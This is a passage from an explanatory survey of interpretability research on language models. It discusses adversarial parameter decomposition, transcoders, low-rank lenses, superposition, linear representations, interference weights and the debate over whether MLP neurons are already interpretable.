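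Because *every* combination of unimportant pieces must be removable, two pieces that cancel each other out both count as important. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on a broad collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of these matter at each token.

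The matrices used fewer pieces in total than their combined rank, which can reach 18,432 (24 matrices, each with rank up to 768). In the second layer, the query matrix needed only 15 pieces and the key matrix 48. Other matrices may still use more pieces than their rank, but much of the simplification comes from the model needing only a few of a matrix's directions on real text. Garg and colleagues found something similar for vision transformers.

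A less obvious drawback is the size of the network that assigns importance. This eight-layer transformer has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. It also processes text in both directions, so the pieces it selects at one token can depend on words that the language model hasn't reached yet.

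### How faithful the pieces are

The table compares the original model with versions built from the pieces. The last column shows what fraction of training the original model had completed when its loss matched that of each version.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
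| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model almost perfectly. Using only the important ones lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 20%. The last column looks worse because loss falls slowly late in training, so a small increase in loss undoes much of the training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their result is comparable to that of the sparse autoencoder in GPT-4 described in the opening section, which recovered about 10%, although they replaced the matrices of every layer rather than just the activations of one. The models differ so much in size that this comparison has limited value.

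The adversarial tests went less well. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. A model that guessed all 50,277 tokens with equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces makes the model much worse than uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every attack. Pieces that play no real part on an input may still each add a little noise. If 1,000 of them each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum is typically about 0.3, which is harmless. But an adversary that removes only the negative ones leaves a sum of about 5. To limit this, the adversary in the tests must use the same multipliers for a whole batch of 128 texts. The researchers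 haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest that it should at least cover the ablations people would want to perform in practice.

### Readability and rival methods

To measure how readable the pieces are, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts in which a piece matters and one "intruder" in which it doesn't. The intruder is easier to spot when the piece is more coherent. They compared the pieces with the features of transcoders, which are wide layers trained to imitate MLPs while activating few units per token. Pieces with importance above 0.1 scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on the model's final predictions.

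Many labels for individual pieces are plausible. In the second layer, for example, one value piece responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and a key piece responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks. But automatic labels sometimes miss what a piece mainly responds to. The labels for two query pieces don't mention that the pieces respond mostly to the tokens just after the start of a text.

The decomposition also had a lower loss than standard transcoders for a given number of active units. But those transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's output, while the decomposition is trained on the final predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on the same objective, the advantage disappeared. The best transcoders then raised the loss by as little as 0.18, compared with 0.32–0.42 for the decomposition.

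However, some of these transcoders were trained on clean inputs from the original model, and they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they instead received the imperfect outputs of earlier transcoders. The decomposition's figures barely changed between the two conditions. The transcoders had apparently adapted to their training conditions, so a low loss under those conditions was poor evidence that they performed the same computation as the original layers.

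Transcoders also suffer from feature splitting. Given a larger dictionary, they replace a general feature with several narrow ones, so the number of features partly reflects the size of the dictionary. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the decomposition still used 6,500 to 7,000 of them (counted somewhat differently from the figure above). They also report that only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for a small and a large transcoder. This is weaker evidence, because pieces from different runs rarely match at all.

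The lack of matches between runs is a serious limitation. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition from several random starting points and paired each piece with its closest counterpart. The average cosine was about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions separately and only 0.28 for whole pieces, compared with 0.81 for standard transcoders. The method had reliably recovered the known mechanisms in toy networks, but two runs on a language model divide the same weights quite differently, so a readable piece from one run may have no equivalent in the other. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a label describes a piece of one valid decomposition, which is not necessarily a distinct part of the network itself.

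### Attention that spans several heads

Unlike an SVD of one head's QK matrix, pieces of the full query and key matrices can reveal a rule that several heads share, because these matrices contain all the heads of a layer side by side. In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, no query or key piece belonged to just one head.

One query piece and one key piece are important on nearly every token, and their interaction is strongest when the two tokens are close together. One head in the layer mostly attends to the previous token, and most of the others also attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that attended to them, while removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference. Someone analyzing the heads one at a time would have found several separate previous-token heads, each with its own rule.

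A more specific query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with a key piece for "it" and another for "there", "here" and, less strongly, "it". Together, these pieces detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". But a linking verb late in a text will also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

Low-rank sparse attention addresses the same problem by replacing the attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He et al., 2026) trains a substitute layer with many heads, few of which are active on any token. Each head has a rank-one OV matrix, so it reads from one direction and writes to one. Some of these heads perform cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours, such as induction. Like a transcoder, the substitute is a new layer that imitates the old one, whereas parameter decomposition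 divides the original weights.

### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to trace whole predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that keeps this prediction, both with and without an adversary.

Six pieces were enough without the adversary. Four of them use the first layer's MLP and the last layer's attention to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the adversary partly restored some of the other pieces.

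When the search included the adversary, the circuit had 150 pieces. Adversarial ablation lowered its probability for "her" to 0.443, so even this circuit isn't complete. The six pieces correctly describe how the model *can* arrive at "her", and removing one of them from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". But they leave out the computations that favour other words and the ones that suppress those words. The researchers interpreted a few of the other pieces in the larger circuit, but didn't try to understand all of it.

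For "The prince lost", the search gave 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 pieces above, at the same tokens. A version without an adversary again had six pieces. Its gender pathway responds in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Running the princess sentence with only the prince's six pieces produced "his", which suggests the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

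A test with brackets shows that removing pieces from a circuit can also give misleading results when no adversary takes part. The full model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the correct closing ">" after "< u , v". Removing the relevant second-layer attention pieces from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so those pieces matter. But removing the same pieces from a circuit found with an adversary left the probability at almost 1 when only the rest of the circuit was running. When an adversary partly restored pieces outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021.

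Bushnaq and colleagues expect any circuit found by masking without an adversary to look too simple. That would include the circuits that Ahmad and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Their training included no adversary, although it did require the masks to preserve all the next-token probabilities, which is stricter than preserving just one answer.

Another way to test a piece is to edit it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with the one for the letter "o" to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, with some side effects on other text. Low-rank adapters trained on 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects. Adapters trained on only ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but disturbed other text more. The researchers acknowledge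 choosing an unusually easy case, in which a few pieces deal with almost nothing but emoticons.

### Tying each piece to a feature

Learning from the final predictions becomes harder as models get deeper, because the signal has to pass back through every later layer. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September 2026, use the activations next to each matrix instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream together with the pieces, and give each feature one piece. The piece is active only when its feature is:

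Wx ≈ Σ gᵢ (vᵢ·x) uᵢ, where gᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if not.

Training minimises the error in Wx and the error of the autoencoder. It drops the requirements that the pieces add up to W and that any combination of unimportant pieces be removable, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects on the results.

Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three pretrained models, using an average of 32 active pieces per token. They measured readability with a similar intruder test, in which random guessing scores 0.20.

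| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces tied to features | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder version | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial, with a local error term | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The adversarial method did no better than chance on the two larger models, so its results on a four-layer model may not carry over. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Bushnaq and colleagues found that the method needs extensive tuning for each new model. The three matrices also have different roles (an MLP's input matrix, an MLP's output matrix, and an attention layer's output matrix), so the scores don't isolate the effect of model size.

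Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces most closely linked to a feature, then used a separately trained autoencoder to check which features changed. In Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the intended feature as when they removed random pieces. For the adversarial method, the ratio was 0.9, no better than random. But even in the successful edits, the change in the intended feature was only about 5% as large as the change in the others.

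These pieces are more readable but less closely tied to the weights. They don't have to add up to W, so they only approximate what the matrix does to typical activations. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Their main experiments test readability and editing, but not how well the model predicts text when the pieces replace its weights.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 pieces, eight times the matrices' combined rank, and used them to re-examine the indirect-object task. Merullo and colleagues had found that one singular direction dominates the connection from inhibition head 8.6 to a later mover head. Cao and colleagues traced the inputs to head 8.6. The strongest included a piece from head 3.0 that responds to repeated names and one from head 5.5 that takes part in induction. Removing one query piece and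 one key piece from head 8.6 largely suppressed the attention that identifies the repeated name.

The account is incomplete. In head 5.5, for example, the method found a piece for tokens that follow any name, but the task depends on tokens that follow one particular name. Several pieces that behave alike are still only partly understood.

### Sparsity as another kind of simplicity

A matrix can also be simple because most of its entries are zero, which is different from having low rank. The n × n identity matrix has only n nonzero entries but full rank, while a matrix filled with ones has rank one and no zeros.

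Rotating the space leaves a matrix's rank unchanged but usually destroys its sparsity. A sparse matrix is therefore simple only in one set of coordinates, and the residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no natural coordinates. Forcing most of the weights to be zero during training fixes a set, because rotated weights would no longer be sparse. Individual coordinates can then come to represent something, and an analyst can read the connections between them without first looking for special directions.

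In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in this way, then pruned them to find the parts needed for simple tasks. At equal loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Like bilinear layers, this approach explains only models built for the purpose. Yan and colleagues' Sparse Weight Decomposition (2026) instead looks for sparse representations of existing weights from which to extract circuits, though Cao and colleagues consider its interpretability limited.

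A circuit with few connections is easier to inspect, but each connection still needs an explanation. In a test from July 2026, only 12–31% of a sparse model's weights had a valid short description.

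## Low-dimensional activations and the arrangement of features

Some weight matrices need few pieces in practice because ordinary text uses only part of what they can do. Researchers can study that part by collecting a layer's activations over many texts and counting the directions they occupy. The count is high in most parts of a language model. Even where it is lower, researchers learn only which subspace contains the activations. They still have to find out what the model represents there, because a small subspace has no built-in axes and can hold more features than it has dimensions.

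### How many dimensions activations use

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared three kinds of activation in Llama-3.1-8B: what a layer's attention heads jointly add to the residual stream, what its MLP adds, and the residual stream itself. All three have 4,096 dimensions. For each kind, they recorded 10 million activation vectors, subtracted the average and computed the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. Dividing each value by the sum of all of them gives shares p₁, p₂, …, and the effective rank is

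exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, this formula gives n. It gives weak directions more weight than their share of the variance. For example, singular values of 10, 5 and 5 have an effective rank of 2.83, although the first direction holds 67% of the variance.

Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs. They kept only an activation's strongest components and counted how many it took to undo 99% of the increase in loss caused by deleting the whole activation.

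| Activation in the middle layer | Effective rank, as a share of 4,096 | Directions needed to recover 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 39.1% |
| MLP output | about 90% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 96.9% |

Attention outputs also had a lower effective rank than the other two in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, and on other datasets. But 39.1% of 4,096 is still about 1,600 directions, and the residual stream, which every layer reads, is close to full rank.

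This seems to conflict with Yu and Wu's finding that activations are low-rank. Much of the difference could come from the measure, since they counted the directions that hold 90% of the squared size, which gives weak directions far less weight. They also studied image models.

Attention outputs are low-rank partly because of the matrix that maps the heads' results back into the residual stream. Wang and colleagues found that this matrix compresses the results further. Their intuitive explanation is that the heads write to overlapping subspaces. In a standard transformer, the heads together have just enough dimensions to fill the residual stream, so any overlap leaves some of the stream's dimensions unused.

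### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Because attention outputs have low rank, many features in a large sparse autoencoder dictionary end up dead, which Wang and colleagues define as never activating over 10 million tokens. In a published set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on the activations with the lowest effective rank had the most dead features. These activations were the attention outputs of every layer and the MLP outputs of the last two layers.

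Some autoencoder features probably never receive a training signal because their directions start out random. If the activations mostly occupy 40% of the dimensions, a random direction has on average only 40% of its squared length inside that subspace, so the feature may respond weakly. Many autoencoders keep only the strongest few features on each input, and a feature that responds weakly may never be among them.

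Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by projecting the initial dictionary onto the strongest singular directions of the activations. The number of dead features fell rapidly and the reconstructions improved. In an autoencoder with a million features, the share of dead features fell from 87% to below 1%. This run also used an optimiser designed for sparse gradients, so the drop was not due to the new starting point alone.

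Here an SVD helped to find features by showing where the dictionary's million directions should start, but the explanation came from the features the autoencoder then found among them.

### Reading hidden states through a low-rank map

A lens converts an activation from the middle of a model into a prediction of the next token, so researchers can see how the prediction develops from layer to layer. The simplest version applies the model's output matrix directly to the activation. Trained versions first multiply the activation by a learned matrix. If the activation has d dimensions, this matrix has d² entries, so hundreds of lenses for a large model require a lot of memory and compute.

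Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, restrict the learned matrix to

L = I + c·BA

where I is the identity matrix, c is a constant, B has r columns and A has r rows. They recommend r = 64. The whole map L doesn't have rank 64, because the identity lets every dimension through. Only the correction BA has low rank.

In GPT-2 Small, the low-rank lens's correction has a sixth as many weights as a full 768 × 768 matrix. At the final layer, its KL divergence from the model's real predictions was within 7% of the full-rank lens's. That difference is small compared with the variation between three training runs of the full-rank lens, whose divergence ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. Averaged over all 12 layers, the divergence was 0.600 for the low-rank lens and 0.543 for the full-rank one. The two lenses had the same top prediction only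 70% of the time, so they aren't interchangeable in the earlier layers.

Truncating a full-rank lens worked much worse. When Pettyjohn and colleagues kept only the 64 largest singular values of the trained full-rank correction, the divergence at the final layer rose by 54%. The truncated correction had only 59% of the original's squared size.

Both results can be true because many different matrices give nearly the same predictions on the activations that the model produces. Training a full-rank correction can change the lens along directions that have little effect on those predictions, and truncation then keeps some of these directions because they are large. If the correction is limited to 64 directions from the start, training has to use them to improve the predictions. The full-rank correction is therefore not evidence that the task needs more than 64 directions, nor does the low-rank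 correction show that the full-rank lens uses only 64.

A person can read the words that a lens predicts. The 64 directions inside it are another matter, because training doesn't determine them uniquely.

### A subspace has no preferred axes

One can write any matrix W of rank r as a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. The first column of A and the first row of B form one rank-one piece, the second column and row form another, and so on. It is tempting to label the pieces one by one. But if R is any invertible r × r matrix,

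(AR)(R⁻¹B) = A(RR⁻¹)B = AB = W.

The factors AR and R⁻¹B give exactly the same matrix but usually different pieces.

For example, suppose a layer reads French text along b₁ and writes a₁, which makes French words more likely. It reads formal text along b₂ and writes a₂, which makes formal words more likely. Then

W = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ.

Choosing an R with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns this into

W = a₁(b₁ − b₂)ᵀ + (a₁ + a₂)b₂ᵀ.

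In the second version, formal text makes both formal and French words more likely, and the other piece cancels the effect on French words. Both versions have short descriptions. They also both give the right output on every input, so no experiment that runs the whole matrix can distinguish them.

The same problem affects activations. An SVD may show that they lie in a plane, but any two independent directions in that plane describe it equally well. SVD picks one pair by requiring the directions to be perpendicular and ordering them by strength. The analyst chooses these criteria, and the directions the model uses need not meet them.

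Weight decay narrows the choice of factors but does not make it unique. It favours factors of balanced size, which rules out matrices R that stretch one factor and shrink the other. But if R is a rotation, AR and R⁻¹B have the same sizes as A and B, so the penalty is unchanged.

### More features than dimensions

Even if something fixed the axes, a plane has only two, and a model may store three or more features in it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the first concrete demonstration of this in trained networks.

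Three features in a plane are enough to see how it works. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0),  f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose each input contains exactly one of these features, at strength one, and all three are equally common. The average activation is zero. The variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5 along the horizontal axis and (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5 along the vertical axis, and the covariance between the axes is zero. The variance is therefore 0.5 in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot distinguish one pair of axes from another. With a finite sample, the pair it returns depends on chance. Since the axes must be at right angles and the features are 120 degrees apart, at most one feature could match an axis, even by chance.

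Changing the frequencies doesn't solve the problem. If f₁ appears in 40% of inputs and the others in 30% each, the first component points along f₁, but the second is vertical, so it separates f₂ from f₃ but doesn't point along either.

The model can still use all three features. Reading along f₁ gives 1 when f₁ is present and −0.5 when f₂ or f₃ is, and a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the error. This works because only one feature is present at a time. When f₁ and f₂ are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5, and when all three are present, the activations cancel completely. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely present together.

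A sparse autoencoder uses the same fact in reverse. In this example, describing an input takes only one nonzero entry with the three directions, but generally takes two with the two axes. This sparsity provides information that the variances don't contain.

Features can interfere much less in a space with thousands of dimensions than in this plane. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so many more than 4,096 directions can be nearly orthogonal. But a residual stream may contain many features at once, and the small errors can add up.

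### Features as directions

All of this assumes that features are directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes two claims that make it more precise. The first is that a model represents a combination of features by adding their vectors. The second is that a longer vector means a more intense feature or greater confidence in it.

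Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces models to represent information in fixed directions. A linear readout computes w·h from an activation h. Adding a vector at right angles to w to the activation doesn't change the result, so the information the readout uses must lie along w for every text. The attention heads' OV matrices and the model's output matrix are linear in this way. The vocabulary also has far more tokens than the activations have dimensions, so tokens have to share directions for properties they have in common.

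The argument assumes that a feature is linearly readable, so it can't be used to establish how many features meet that condition. A network can also use activations nonlinearly, for example through its MLPs. Saurez and colleagues show this with a small transformer that learned division modulo 97. With an MLP in place of its linear output layer, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear readout of the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear readout succeeded too. The model could therefore learn a linearly readable representation, but it didn't need one when its output layer was nonlinear.

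Ordinary language models showed considerable linear structure. In Llama 3-8B, the activation for a word such as "France" was closer to activations for descriptions of its own class, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", than to those for descriptions of other classes in 86–98% of attention heads, depending on whether the classes were countries, animals, cartoon characters or emotions.

Hewitt gives counterexamples to the claims about addition and intensity, using steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Vectors with the same direction but four different lengths steered a language model towards four different tasks. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one.

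Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may have little to do with the activations that normal text produces. Hewitt rejects this objection, arguing that nobody has clearly defined a natural vector, but accepts that some directions may still behave linearly. The result is a reason for caution when labelling singular vectors in low-rank methods, because a singular vector is only a direction, and a label that is correct at one strength may be wrong at another.

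### Categories, hierarchies and circles

Some properties need more than one dimension. A text can be about any of many countries, and one direction can't place every pair of countries equally far apart. In general, k values span at most k − 1 dimensions around their average. For example, the four answer letters in Chinchilla form a tetrahedron, which spans three dimensions.

Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the values of a category form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three values. They also proposed that different levels of a hierarchy are represented by directions at right angles, given a suitable measure of angle. Suppose the vector for "bird" is a + b and the vector for "mammal" is a + m, where a stands for "animal" and is at right angles to both b and m. Going from mammal to bird adds b − m, which changes the kind of animal but leaves the component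 along a the same.

Whether an SVD finds these directions depends on which inputs are in the sample. If the sample contains only texts about birds and mammals, the "animal" direction a is part of the average, so centring the data removes it, and the SVD finds b − m. To find a, the sample also needs texts about something else, such as vehicles.

Days of the week are a different case because they have a cyclic order. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Hewitt discusses, found that language models arrange them in a ring. In an idealised version, the seven days are spaced 51.4 degrees apart on a circle. Moving two days ahead is then a rotation by 102.9 degrees, and the same 2 × 2 matrix performs this rotation for every starting day.

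Neither axis of this plane has a good label on its own. On an axis through Tuesday, Tuesday has a value of 1, but Monday and Wednesday both have a value of 0.62. A linear readout can still identify each day, even though the feature isn't one direction, because the dot product with a day's position is largest for that day. The same is true of many other circular representations.

If all seven days are equally common, the variance is 0.5 in every direction, as with the three features 120 degrees apart, so principal component analysis can't distinguish three separate features from one circular feature. A plot of the individual activations would show three clusters for the separate features and a ring of seven clusters for the circular one.

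The table shows what an SVD of centred activations can recover if the features of interest stand out from everything else. The first three rows also assume that the features are uncorrelated.

| Arrangement | What the SVD recovers | What else an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal features, unequal variances | Each feature's direction | A label |
| Orthogonal features, equal variances | Their shared subspace | Sparsity or interventions to choose axes |
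| More features than dimensions | Their shared subspace | Sparsity or known examples |
| A category with k values | Up to k − 1 dimensions | Clusters or class labels |
| A circle | Its plane | The order of the points |

Other low-rank methods can do better by adding information. Lee and colleagues' contrastive method uses a property the analyst chose beforehand. Bushnaq and colleagues' stochastic decomposition uses the fact that few pieces matter on each input, which was enough to separate the pentagon's five features.

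### Unwanted connections between features

Knowing the features still doesn't make the weights between them easy to read. Suppose a layer should copy each of the three features in the plane to its own output. The ideal table of connections is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank three. Because everything passes through two dimensions, the real table can have at most rank two. Writing along f₁, f₂ and f₃ and reading along the same directions gives

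1, −0.5, −0.5
−0.5, 1, −0.5
−0.5, −0.5, 1.

The six entries of −0.5 don't correspond to anything the layer is supposed to do. A different scale or choice of directions would change them, but by the Eckart–Young theorem every rank-two matrix differs from the identity by a squared error of at least 1. Low rank makes a matrix shorter to write down, but here it also creates connections that make the matrix harder to interpret.

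Olah, Turner and Conerly studied such connections in toy models in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). They consider them a central obstacle to describing a whole model through its weights, rather than explaining one prediction at a time. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson measured them in a trained transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026).

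The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so the table of direct connections from input tokens to output tokens has about 17 million entries, but the residual stream limits its rank to 256. The researchers trained a transcoder to get features for the MLP, then multiplied out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave 331 million virtual weights.

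One example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse, yet an analyst who sorted the connections by size would see it first.

Turner and colleagues therefore used two other measures. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so harmful weights score below zero. Its effectiveness estimates how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse:

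½ × average over the text of Var(a),

where a lists the amounts that the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance uses the model's probabilities for those tokens. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect on the predictions, and its variance is zero. Adding 1 to the score of a token with probability 0.1 gives 0.045, but for a token with probability one in a million it gives about 0.0000005. A large weight may thus do almost nothing because it favours a token that other parts of the model have already ruled out.

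The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from the same token. Sorting by effectiveness instead of weight size put "T" first and "E" second, both of which follow "IN" in capitalised words. Weight size was still helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest weights already pointed to plausible tokens.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were helpful, while the middle range contained both helpful and harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping just 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, seriously damaged the predictions.

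Interference therefore explains only part of the difficulty. Nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, still about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit, and that 13.6%, or 45 million, provide 99%. They suspect that a better choice of features is needed, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech. The estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of removing many together. Training also ended while the loss was still falling, so a fully trained model might have fewer harmful weights.

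### Are neurons already readable?

The narrow residual stream has no natural axes, but the wider hidden layer of an MLP does. These axes are its neurons, the only units determined by the architecture. The MLP's output is a sum of contributions from neurons, each of which measures the input along one direction, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result along another direction. (In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two such measurements.) Rotating the hidden layer changes what it computes. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1).

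Researchers largely stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. In 2023 a paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread described a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition was the leading explanation, though it isn't the only possible one. If a layer has two neurons and its two features lie along the orthogonal directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A change of axes would then separate the features.

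Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped establish the earlier view. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in spare space for later layers to recover. He now says that no later layer reads this combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

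He argues that the last layer of InceptionV1 is unreadable because of the network's architecture and because the tools are weak. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as all cars, whereas superposition would predict a mixture of unrelated concepts.

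For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He explains most of the apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

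He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. The explanation also makes polysemanticity hard to demonstrate, because a few small steps can connect almost any two concepts. He followed neurons through training, which is a better test than judging afterwards whether their examples seem related.

This is compatible with the measurements of interference weights, which concern connections through the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. She also points out that the adversarial parameter decomposition found fewer MLP pieces in use than there are neurons. The pieces varied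 greatly between runs, but their number was fairly stable, so the count is some evidence for her view.

### Tests of the neuron view

Several groups have tested how useful neurons are for explaining networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and they use the neurons to trace circuits.

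*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents then described what makes each neuron fire. Given the description, a judge model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a label such as "the American West" might be enough to pick out texts for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Predicting the neuron's activation token by token is harder. Replacing strong activations with predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons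 are genuinely polysemantic.

A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs yet have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John". When Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs instead, they found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against neurons mixing concepts within a single activation, though a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

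In replies, people outside these groups question how widely the results apply. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work at Goodfire but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to commercial models with unpublished architectures. testingthewaters adds that interpretability was meant to help anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions that fit a neuron's usual texts may not be enough for that.

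inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the test of removing weak activations to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons that each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and 6 times.

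The 92.2% figure also leaves out an MLP that Tigges and colleagues left intact and that every token passes through. If that MLP is counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Choosing the strongest neurons from the whole active set, including that MLP, lowers this to 12%.

Expert neurons may look clear partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

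These counts suggest that a full explanation of a prediction would be very long, even if every neuron had a good label. They don't show whether the labels are good, since each neuron could have a single function even in a model that uses 286,000 of them per token. The group says it will test Cammarata's 90% estimate next.

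## Neural collapse

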